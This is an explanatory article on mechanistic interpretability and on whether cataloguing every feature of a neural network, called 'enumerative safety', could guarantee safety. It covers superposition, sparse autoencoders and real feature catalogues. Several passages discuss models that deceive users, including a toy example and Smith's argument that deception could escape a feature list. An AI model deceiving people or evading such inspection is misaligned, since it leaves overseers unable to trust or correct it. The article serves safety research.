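# Enumerative Safety: Can AI Be Made Safe by Cataloguing Everything Inside a Model?

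## What does it mean to reverse-engineer a neural network?

Enumerative safety is a proposal for assuring that an AI system is safe by listing every feature inside its neural network, checking the list, and concluding that the network will never do certain harmful things. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs. Engineers design the procedure by which a network learns, but nobody writes the rules it learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the result as a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. Reverse-engineering a network means working backwards from the trained network to the rules it learned, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program.

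A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. An input, such as a sentence, enters as a list of numbers, and each layer turns the list it receives into a new one. The layer multiplies the incoming numbers by coefficients called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, but a layer's outputs, called activations, vary with the input. A neuron is one position in a layer's output list, so a layer with 512 neurons maps each input to a point in a 512-dimensional space.

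Transformers, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, follow this pattern, but each layer also adds its results to a shared running vector called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention modules mostly move information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position.

### Features, and neurons that mix them

Anyone who has the weights can print all of these numbers, but saying what they stand for is harder. The natural place to start is with single neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found some that respond to curves at one angle and another that responds to dogs' heads in any pose. They proposed that the basic unit of a network is the feature, and that features correspond to directions in the activations. A direction is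 a fixed ratio between the activations of neurons, such as two parts of one to one part of another. A neuron with a single clear meaning is a special case, in which the feature's direction involves only that neuron.

A feature is a property of the input or an intermediate variable that the network represents, usually as a direction. This definition is not fully settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and tentatively favoured one. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that changing a feature should change the behaviour associated with it. They also allow for features that form curved or many-dimensional shapes, and for concepts a network uses that have no natural description in human language.

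Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they have no single clear meaning. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, which researchers can't examine separately.

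The number of possible states in a neural network is a serious obstacle to making any kind of list of what it contains. Even if each neuron in a layer of 512 could only be on or off, the layer would have about 10^154 possible states. Bricken and colleagues see no way to search or enumerate a space that large unless it breaks down into parts that people can understand separately.

### Three features in two dimensions

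A leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other somewhat. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks that they trained to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it.

Take three features and two dimensions. Two features would fit at right angles and leave each other undisturbed. With three that are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with directions

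w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

To store an input, the network multiplies each direction by the value of its feature and adds the results. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction, which means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the products. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. That −0.5 is the interference, and it makes the other two features look slightly negative when one is present.

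| Feature values | Stored vector | Read-out | Read-out after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is present, ReLU removes the interference and the read-out is perfect. When two are present, each is read out at half its true value. When all three are present, they cancel, so the stored vector is the same as for an input with no features.

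Whether superposition is worth the interference depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three features is present on one input in twenty, independently of the others, two or more occur together on about 0.7% of inputs. If each is present on half of inputs, this rises to 50%. This is why superposition needs sparse features, which are absent from most inputs. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the interference terms as the distortion that comes with the added capacity.

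The non-linear step matters just as much. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses the even smaller case of two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a read-out with ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear read-out leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

All this is solid for toy models, but in large language models superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can arise in other ways. Bricken and colleagues give an example. Suppose a network has one neuron, which either fires or does not. Exactly one of four equally likely features is present each time, and each feature determines a different next word. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both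 the first and the second, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, so the neuron ends up responding to two features even though nothing is in superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sums of a few directions drawn from a long unknown list, researchers can try to recover that list. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small, separate network that they train on recorded activations of the model under study, without changing that model's weights. Bricken and colleagues recorded 8 billion activations from a 512-neuron layer and focused their analysis on an SAE that rewrote them in terms of 4,096 directions. The set of directions an SAE learns is called its dictionary, and each direction is a candidate feature.

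Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use a particularly simple version. An activation vector x first passes through the encoder, which computes one coefficient for every dictionary entry:

c = ReLU(Mx + b).

The matrix M has one row per entry, and the numbers in b act as thresholds. After ReLU most coefficients are zero, which means that most entries are absent from this activation. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the entries' directions fᵢ:

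x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Whatever part of x the sum fails to reproduce, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts M and b to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁.

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The sparsity penalty, α‖c‖₁, is the sum of the coefficients multiplied by α, a weight the researchers choose. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of every direction at one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions to match, without making the SAE any sparser.

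The triangle shows why the penalty is necessary. Its three directions add up to zero, so the stored vector (1, 0) equals both w₁ and 1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ + 0.5w₃. Both descriptions have zero reconstruction error, but the coefficients add up to 1 in the first and 2.5 in the second. Minimising the penalty therefore selects the first, which contains only the feature that was present.

The penalty also makes coefficients too small. With α = 0.1 and w₁ as the only active entry, the loss for that vector is (1 − c)² + 0.1c, which is smallest at c = 0.95 rather than at the true value of 1. Barez and colleagues call this effect shrinkage, and it means that even a perfect dictionary would leave a little reconstruction error. Some newer designs avoid shrinkage. A Top-k SAE, for instance, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients.

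The encoder is a compromise too. An exhaustive search for the sparsest non-negative combination would correctly recover (1, 1, 0) from the triangle, where the simple read-out gave two halves. (No method could recover (1, 1, 1), because no trace of it remains.) But exhaustive search becomes intractable for large dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues also preferred a single pass through a simple encoder partly because a stronger method might recover features that are in some sense present in the activations but that the model itself cannot use.

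### How a direction gets its label

A trained dictionary is a list of unnamed directions. To name an entry, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. When there are thousands of entries, they use a language model to do this. In the procedure Cunningham and colleagues follow, the language model reads passages on which an entry is active and writes a short description. It then predicts, from the description alone, how active the entry will be on other passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

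Among the first five entries in one of their dictionaries, "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and a label about legal terms and court cases scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning that predictions from that label were slightly negatively correlated with the entry's actual activity. On average, the entries still scored much higher than single neurons or random directions in the early layers, but this advantage had nearly disappeared by the last layer.

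Even a good score shows only that the description fits the inputs, and the model may not use the direction at all. A stronger test is to change the direction and see how the output changes. When Cunningham and colleagues removed an entry that responds to apostrophes, the prediction for the letter "s" fell most, as expected if the model uses the entry to complete words like "let's". Such tests matter because Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

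Dictionaries have other weaknesses as definitive lists. Barez and colleagues describe an entry for words that start with S that stays inactive on "short" because a separate entry for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. They also report that two training runs of the same SAE from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their entries. Frequent entries with clear meanings tend to recur, while rare ones vary. It seems safest to treat a dictionary as one of several workable descriptions of the activations.

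### Three different aims

People use "understanding a network" to mean at least three different things. The most modest is labelling its parts, which produces a catalogue, such as a dictionary or a list of neurons, with a description of what each entry stands for. Even an accurate catalogue can leave unexplained how the network gets from one entry to the next.

Explaining one behaviour requires knowing how features connect. The central concept is the circuit, a set of features and the weights between them that together carry out one computation. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues looked at the weights from an early, cruder curve detector to a later one. These weights form a five-by-five grid, and the strong positive ones trace out the curve, so one can see from the weights how the later detector works.

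A standard test case for language models is a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to somebody. The model should complete it with "Bob". Cunningham and colleagues ran a 410-million-parameter model on a version with Vanessa in Bob's place, then copied the coefficients of selected dictionary entries into the original run. They needed fewer such changes to shift the model's prediction by a given amount than when they used principal components, a standard statistical choice of directions. This is progress on one behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit usually counts as successful if it reproduces the model's performance on a chosen set of examples. Meeting that standard provides little evidence about inputs outside the set.

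Completely reverse-engineering a network means explaining how its mechanisms produce all of its behaviour on every input. The curve detectors show how much more this requires than explaining one behaviour. Olah and colleagues supported their interpretation with seven kinds of evidence. For example, they checked that the neurons respond as expected to artificial curves, and they set all the weights of a replacement circuit by hand and found that it largely mimicked the original. This is very strong evidence for an explanation of a few neurons. Yet they could not rule out that some rare, different stimulus also activates the detectors, and they acknowledged many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. Someone studying how the network detects curves can reasonably ignore both gaps, but the gaps would matter for a claim that the detectors never respond to anything else.

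Interpretability researchers disagree about whether complete reverse engineering is worth pursuing. Some think partial understanding can never rule out hidden failures. Others would rather work on specific safety tasks that partial understanding already helps with. According to Barez and colleagues, even supporters of complete reverse engineering acknowledge that current tools fall far short of it.

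## How would a list of all features make a model safe?

The case for enumerative safety starts from a limit of testing. Developers usually evaluate a model by averaging its results on a sample of inputs, which tells them how it behaves on similar inputs. For safety, people often want a stronger guarantee, such as that the model will never lie to its users. This is a universal claim, one that covers every possible input, including those nobody has thought of. Olah (2023) points out in *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal essay on the long-term goals of interpretability research, that machine learning doesn't typically deal with such claims.

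Testing estimates how often a model deceives the user, averaged over some distribution of inputs. The universal claim is that the model does not deceive the user on any input. Suppose a developer samples a million conversations and finds no deception. With 95% confidence, the true rate is then below about 3 in a million, since a higher rate would have produced at least one deceptive conversation more than 95% of the time. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day could still have up to about 300 deceptive ones a day. This bound holds only if users' conversations come from the same distribution as the tests, and people who want a model to misbehave deliberately look for unusual inputs.

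Developers cannot test a model on every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10^94 possible prompts that are only 20 items long. Developers can currently find jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, only through testing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically.

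### Checking the parts instead of the inputs

A network has an enormous number of possible inputs, but it processes all of them with the same weights. If it also uses a fixed set of features, a fact about all of those features and their connections is indirectly a fact about how the network processes every input. Similarly, an engineer can show that no train will reach a platform by checking that no track leads to it, without watching any trains.

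In a section of their superposition paper called "The Strategic Picture of Superposition", Elhage and colleagues say they want confidence that a model will never do things like "deliberately deceive" or "manipulate". They think the ability to enumerate all of a model's features would be a promising tool for getting it. Researchers could then make claims about every basic unit of the network's computation (a universal quantifier), which would bring them closer to showing that certain types of circuit do not exist.

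Elhage and colleagues give two reasons for listing every feature instead of looking only for deception. First, a full list could reveal "unknown unknowns", the safety problems that nobody has thought to look for. Second, superposition makes direct searches unreliable. A researcher might compare a model's activations with those from known examples of deception, but unrelated features can have overlapping directions, so the activations may look similar even when no deception is involved.

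Olah is wary of searching for an expected feature, even in a model without superposition. An image classifier may have detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the layer before its detector for dogs' heads. If researchers train a simple classifier on that earlier layer, it will predict dogs' heads very accurately, and they may wrongly conclude that the layer already has a dog-head feature. He therefore prefers to start from small parts, where researchers can check claims rigorously, and build up.

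If each feature in a layer had its own neuron, a list of the neurons would also be a list of the features. Superposition prevents this. Elhage and colleagues call any method that makes enumeration possible a "solution to superposition", and they consider three approaches: training models without superposition, recovering the feature directions from an ordinary model after training, and combining the two. SAEs take the second approach. Elhage and colleagues expected all three to work on toy models but to be very difficult for large language models.

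"Toy Models of Superposition" also qualifies the argument. A model that represents the world has to represent unsavoury behaviour too, for example to summarise a fraud trial. So although a complete list would make it easy to check for a "deceptive behaviour" feature, the absence of one is not really the goal. The paper suggests making claims about circuits instead, such as that no deception feature takes part in circuits X, Y and Z. It does not specify what X, Y and Z would be.

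Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and he thinks it could work only if researchers solve both superposition and the problem of scaling their methods to large models. He suggests it might help to worry only about "deliberate" failures and not every mistake, but says it is very unclear how to define that distinction formally.

Cunningham and colleagues used the phrase "enumerative safety" in September 2023, in the conclusion of their SAE paper, where they called it an "ambitious dream" and credited the idea to Elhage and colleagues. A critical blog post, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, also has a section with that name. The phrase does not appear in Olah's essay or in the strategy section of the superposition paper, and it is unclear who coined it.

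### Six premises

Neither Olah nor Elhage and colleagues break the argument into steps, but it seems to need all of the following:

1. The list is complete. It includes every feature the model uses in any computation.
2. Every entry is legible. People, or tools they have good reason to trust, can tell what it stands for or what it does.
3. People can state harms in terms of entries. For example, they can translate "the model deliberately deceives" into a condition on features and the connections between them.
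4. Facts about entries imply facts about behaviour. If no part of the network meets the condition, the model does not do the harmful thing.
5. All this holds on every input, including inputs unlike those that researchers used to build the list.
6. Researchers can do the work at an affordable cost.

The guarantee depends on the first five, while affordability determines whether anyone can obtain it for a model that people actually use.

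Success on one premise may do little for the others. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reported features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, power seeking and unsafe code, among other things, which is progress on legibility. But the paper stressed that it had not shown any of these features to be useful for safety, and that a satisfactory analysis would probably require understanding the circuits they belong to. CeSIA's *Critiques of Interpretability*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, also objects that risk often comes from high-level behaviours and not from individual features. If so, inspecting features one at a time would miss the danger even with a perfect list.

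Elhage and colleagues doubt that studying a model on only a narrow kind of text can support safety claims, which need explanations that hold across the whole training distribution and outside it. Such a study might be easier, with little superposition to untangle, because in their toy models, features that tend to occur together are often at right angles and so don't interfere.

Cost was a concern early on. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, showed that an SAE could recover nearly all the features in artificial data whose true features were known. The researchers then tried a small language model with 256-dimensional activations and found very weak evidence of more than 100,000 features. They warned that, at that ratio, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training the models. One of them later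 regretted publishing the number because readers had made too much of it. The experiment also shows why completeness is hard to confirm. Several signs indicated when the dictionary was the right size for the artificial data, but the same signs were too unclear to use on the language model.

Somebody also has to read the list. Olah hopes that features will form organised families, which would make reading it easier, and he accepts that AI systems may have to do some of the work. He worries, however, about relying on one AI to audit the safety of another. There may be ways around this problem, but he expects many of them to make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods.

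### A network with six features

To see how the check is supposed to work, imagine a network with the six features below. The first two take values between 0 and 1 depending on the input, and the network computes the others from them.

| Feature | What it stands for | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | The text describes a fraud | Read from the input |
| B | The user has asked for fiction | Read from the input |
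| C | Somebody is deceiving somebody | ReLU(A) |
| D | Warn the user | ReLU(C) |
| E | Invent events | ReLU(B) |
| F | State something false | ReLU(E) |

The claim to prove is that the network never states anything false unless the user has asked for fiction. Only E feeds F, and only B feeds E. If B is 0, then E = ReLU(0) = 0 and F = ReLU(0) = 0, whatever the value of A. This proof covers every possible input and doesn't require running the network. The network does have a deception feature, C, but the only path from C leads to a warning. This is the kind of result Elhage and colleagues suggest, in which a deception feature exists but takes no part in the harmful circuit.

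Even here, a drawing of the connections is not enough. If E were ReLU(B + 0.2), the diagram would look the same, but F would be 0.2 when B is 0. The labels must also be accurate. If B also responds to requests for jokes, F is still active only when B is, but this no longer shows that the network states falsehoods only when the user has asked for fiction.

Now suppose the network has a seventh feature that is missing from the list:

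G = ReLU(C − 0.9), and F = ReLU(E + 10G).

If A is 1 and B is 0, then C is 1, G is 0.1 and F is 1. The deception feature makes the network state something false although nobody asked for fiction. But if C never went above 0.9 in the data used to build the list, G was always 0 in that data, and the six listed features reproduce all the recorded activations perfectly. The researchers check the same six features as before, find the same paths and give the same all-clear, which is now false.

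Listing six of a model's seven features doesn't make it 86% certain that the model is safe, because the missing feature could be the one that makes it unsafe. An incomplete list is much better for showing that a harmful path exists than for showing that none does. Adding features to the list doesn't remove a path already found, although an unlisted feature might suppress its effect.

Someone who could inspect every weight in this network would notice that F receives a contribution from something not on the list. In a real network, a missing feature can go unnoticed in the dictionary's reconstruction error, which is not always negligible. Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in a 70-million-parameter language model with an SAE's reconstruction of them. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words it is choosing between, rose from 25 to 40, which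 means the model had been using information that the reconstruction left out.

### Smith's objection

A bigger dictionary might reduce the error, but Lewis Smith argues that a list of features might never fully describe what a model computes, because the model may do some of its computation without features of the kind that people can list. He makes this argument in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, which he wrote while working on interpretability at Google DeepMind.

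Smith starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent the variables they use as directions in their activations. In the weak form, which Smith considers well supported, networks represent many variables this way. In the strong form, they represent essentially all of them this way, so the whole computation consists of operations on such directions. Finding more directions confirms the weak form but provides little evidence for the strong one.

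*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives a strong version of the hypothesis, in which a sparse dictionary can decompose a model's activations into meaningful features. Smith treats meaning separately, and uses the term "monosemanticity assumption" for the idea that each direction has a single meaning, which people can understand in isolation. A model could satisfy the strong hypothesis and still use many directions that make no sense to people. A large enough catalogue completely describes the model only if the hypothesis and the assumption are both true, and Smith thinks enumerative safety relies on both.

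He gives several reasons to doubt that every direction has a single clear meaning. Even everyday concepts are hard to count, since it isn't obvious whether "dog" and "greyhound" are two simple concepts or one concept and a variation on it. A direction's role can also depend on the circuit it is part of. When Smith studied how small language models handle relative clauses, he found features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the passages that activated them most strongly suggested something more specific. Someone labelling those features from the passages alone would have missed what they did in the circuit.

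His clearest example is the counter in a computer program's loop, which tracks how many times the program has repeated a step. The program can't work without it, but the counter need not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network has a variable like this, a researcher who collects the texts that activate it may find nothing in common between them. The variable makes sense only to someone who already understands the procedure it belongs to.

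Smith's case against the strong hypothesis draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A spreadsheet cell that contains a price represents it explicitly, because one can point to the part that stands for the price. A system represents something tacitly when it reliably behaves in accordance with it, although no separate part stands for it. Dennett argued that some representation has to be tacit. A chess player might look up an explicit rule for how knights move, but would then need to know how to apply it. If that required another explicit rule, the regress would never end, so at some point the player must be able to apply a rule without consulting another.

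The same could be true of things that matter for safety. Smith discusses AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it chooses one move over another because a search 200 moves deep gave the first a better expected result. The program explicitly represents its choice, but perhaps not its reasons, which lie in the search as a whole. Bacteria pursue reproductive success effectively, though no part of them represents that goal. A model might likewise behave deceptively without a deception feature in the relevant circuit.

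Smith, who has worked on SAEs, thinks they may still be perfectly good for finding examples of worrying representations. He objects to guarantees that rest on having found everything. He is unsure how many researchers believe the strong version of the hypothesis, but he thinks research plans often assume it.

### How far the replies go

The loop counter is hard to label separately, but the argument of Elhage and colleagues doesn't require separate labels, because a claim about circuits can define an entry by what feeds it and what it affects. Cunningham and colleagues show on a small scale how to trace these connections, using a feature that predicts a closing bracket. They chose 20 passages in which it was strongly active, then removed each feature in the previous layer in turn to see which removals weakened it most. Repeating this layer by layer produces a tree of causes. The same method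 could in principle reveal what a counter does, although 20 passages can't show how a feature behaves on every input.

Elhage and colleagues also give a reason to expect networks to represent things as directions. Most of the arithmetic in a network is linear, which makes directions the natural format for its information. Non-linear codes are possible, but Elhage and colleagues suspect that they are generally inefficient. They add that even their examples of non-linear codes can be viewed as linear ones with more exotic features. Viewing the codes this way may help keep a list of features complete, but it would make the list less legible, because people would struggle to understand the exotic features.

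The objection about tacit representation is harder to answer. A defender can point out that even a search whose reasons are tacit consists of steps that the network carries out with its weights. Olah expects that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits. If he is right, a complete account of the circuits would include the search, but it might have no entry for deception. Researchers would then have to recognise deception as a pattern across many entries that look harmless individually, and they would need a definition of deception in terms of the network's mechanisms to do so. Elhage and colleagues left that definition open when they wrote of circuits X, Y and Z. The missing definition seems to be the weakest point in the argument, because even a complete and perfectly labelled list would not supply it.

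*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a defence of the field, cites formal verification as a precedent. Programmers have proved mathematically that complex programs, including versions of the Linux kernel, meet their specifications, so proving things about complicated systems is not hopeless in general. The comparison is limited, though, because verification starts from a precise specification and code that people wrote, and a trained network has neither.

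In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team at Google DeepMind had stopped aiming for a complete understanding of models. The team now chooses safety-relevant problems on which it can measure progress using today's models.

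## How much of real networks has been catalogued?

Since 2020, several groups have tried to describe every unit in some part of a real network, where a unit may be a neuron, a dictionary entry or a single weight. Their catalogues are hard to compare because "coverage" can mean the share of units that have a label, the accuracy of the labels, or the share of the network's computation that the catalogue reproduces. A catalogue can do well on one measure and badly on another.

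### Labelling every neuron

InceptionV1, an image classifier, has only about 10,000 neurons, so a small group could hope to look at all of them. In 2020, the researchers who had studied its curve detectors published a catalogue of the 1,056 neurons in the network's first five layers. They looked at the images that activated each neuron most, generated artificial images to activate it, and checked which neurons it was connected to. They sorted the neurons into families. Most neurons in the first layer detect edges at a particular angle or contrasts between colours. By the fifth layer, some neurons detect fur, the boundaries of objects and, crudely, small heads.

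The researchers acknowledged that this was rough. They studied a few neurons in great detail but gave many others only a few minutes, and they considered some of the families just convenient groupings. Many neurons in the fifth layer had no simple description. Around the same time, the group estimated, based on its own judgement, that it understood about 3,000 of the network's neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers.

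Some of the gaps may have been there because neurons were the wrong unit to catalogue. Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the same five layers, with two to eight times as many dictionary entries as neurons, and found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable contributed to interpretable features.

Language models have far too many neurons to catalogue by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) therefore had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. A label scored well if a language model could use it to predict the neuron's activity, a method Cunningham and colleagues later used for dictionary entries. One label, which the news site The Decoder quotes, is "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

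Every neuron got a label, but only a little over 1,000 labels, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly, that people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4, and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. The labels also described only which inputs activate a neuron. A neuron that responds to full stops would get the same label whether it helps count sentences or predict a capital letter.

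Even a high score can be misleading. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point to a unit from the GPT-2 work that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covers every "stop" still gets a high score. If a text contains "stop" 1,000 times, 50 of them after "don't" or "can't", the label's recall is 100%, because it covers every case in which the unit is active. Its precision is only 5%, because the unit is active in 50 of the 1,000 cases the label covers. For enumerative safety, poor recall would probably be worse, because the label would miss some of the cases in which the unit is active.

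Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, ran two stricter tests on the GPT-2 XL labels. They checked whether a neuron was active on all and only the texts that referred to the concept in its label. They also intervened on neurons to see whether the model used them to represent that concept. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect on the model's use of the concept.

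It is also unclear how well automated scores measure what a network has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that these scores fail to separate a trained network from a random one. A random network has learned nothing, so a good average score can't by itself show that a catalogue describes what a network learned in training.

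### Sixteen million entries for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues built a dictionary for GPT-4 by training a Top-k SAE with 16 million entries on activations from 40 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The activations came from a single layer, about five-sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of the entries were dead, meaning they were never active in 10 million tokens. By comparison, only about 12 million of the 34 million entries in Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were alive.

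An entry can activate on some inputs and still have no clear meaning. When Gao and colleagues sampled an entry's activations at random, many of them did not fit a single meaning, especially in GPT-4. They hoped that better methods and larger dictionaries would fix this.

To find out how much of the computation the dictionary captured, they ran GPT-4 on the SAE's reconstruction of the layer, as Cunningham and colleagues had done with a much smaller model. There are different ways to express how much worse this makes the predictions. A common one compares the damage with what happens when researchers set the layer's activations to zero:

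share of loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original).

Here L is the average prediction loss, and lower is better. The dictionary scored 98.2%, but setting the activations to zero damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss as GPT-4 running on the reconstruction. It would take 10% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-4.

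Some made-up numbers show how both figures can be true. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2, rises to 12 when the activations are set to zero, and is 2.18 when the reconstruction replaces them. The reconstruction then recovers 9.82 of the 10-point difference, or 98.2%. But loss falls slowly as training grows. If using ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by only 0.18, a model trained with a tenth of the computing power would also have a loss of 2.18.

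The 10% figure means that leaving out the reconstruction error lowers GPT-4's performance about as much as cutting its training by 90%. It is not the share of GPT-4's features that the dictionary contains. The loss is still large for a catalogue that is supposed to be complete. The test also replaced only one layer, and replacing every layer would presumably do more damage, because the errors could build up.

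The test also didn't require anybody to understand the entries. Gao and colleagues tried a more demanding version on GPT-2 small. They used an automated method that needs little compute to describe each entry as a set of short word patterns, calculated the entry's activity from those patterns alone, and ran the model on the result. The quality of the descriptions varied enormously. One had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. Together, the descriptions explained more of the model than bigrams do, which predict each word from the one before it. Bigrams are an easy baseline to beat, although simple word patterns could never have captured complicated meanings. The test seems well designed for enumerative safety, because a catalogue gets credit only for computation that its descriptions account for.

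### Dictionaries for every layer

Google DeepMind has aimed for breadth, releasing dictionaries for Gemma, Google's family of open models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and for selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The second project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

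The new release also includes transcoders, which are trained to imitate an MLP's computation using a sparse set of entries. Transcoders make it easier to trace how entries in one layer affect entries in later ones. Some of the new tools span several layers because a model can spread a single feature across multiple layers.

Google DeepMind's description of the release as "full coverage at scale" means that it provides tools for every layer of the models it covers, not that the dictionaries contain every feature. Each layer has dictionaries with about 16,000 and 256,000 entries, and four layers in each model also have one with about a million. McDougall and colleagues note that smaller SAEs completely miss some features that larger ones capture, and they list measuring how much is missing as an open problem. Adding up the entries wouldn't give the number of features, because when the team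 combined dictionaries from different layers, it found entries that stood for more or less the same concept.

To check each entry's description, McDougall and colleagues had a language model use it to sort passages where the entry was active from passages where it wasn't. Entries that were active less often tended to have slightly better descriptions. But the team points out that researchers still don't agree on how to measure the quality of an SAE or its entries.

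### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers have come closer to complete explanations of small networks that learn a single mathematical task. A standard example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Several studies concluded that such networks rediscover known algorithms, including on group arithmetic, which extends addition to operations such as rotating and reflecting a shape.

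Some networks solve this with what researchers call the Clock algorithm. They represent each number as an angle and add the angles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The total is 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network stores cosines and sines instead of the angles themselves, so it needs formulas such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

This involves multiplying activations by each other, which a transformer's attention modules can do.

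Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add numbers that wrap around at 59, and found that some use a different method, the Pizza algorithm, which starts with the midpoint between the two numbers on the clock face. For 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock, the midpoint lies in the direction of 15°, and twice that is 30°, which is again 1 o'clock. A network can do this by averaging and taking absolute values, without multiplying activations. When two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the clock, their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. Some networks run several imperfect copies of the algorithm and combine the results, which may help with this.

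Small changes in a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several algorithms in parallel, and others used more complicated ones. Researchers therefore can't assume that an explanation of one network applies to another, even when both learned the same task from the same data. Enumerative safety would require at least rechecking the catalogue for every new model.

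An explanation is also least necessary for guaranteeing the behavior of these small networks, because a developer can test all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions.

### Networks built to be easier to read

The alternative to building a dictionary is to train a network that is easier to describe. Bricken and colleagues gave up on this in 2023, after they limited how many neurons could be active at once and found that neurons with several meanings still formed. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) mainly limited the number of connections between neurons instead.

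Researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few input and output connections.

Gao and colleagues then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it when they froze everything else at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss. Removing a circuit severely damaged the network's performance on that task.

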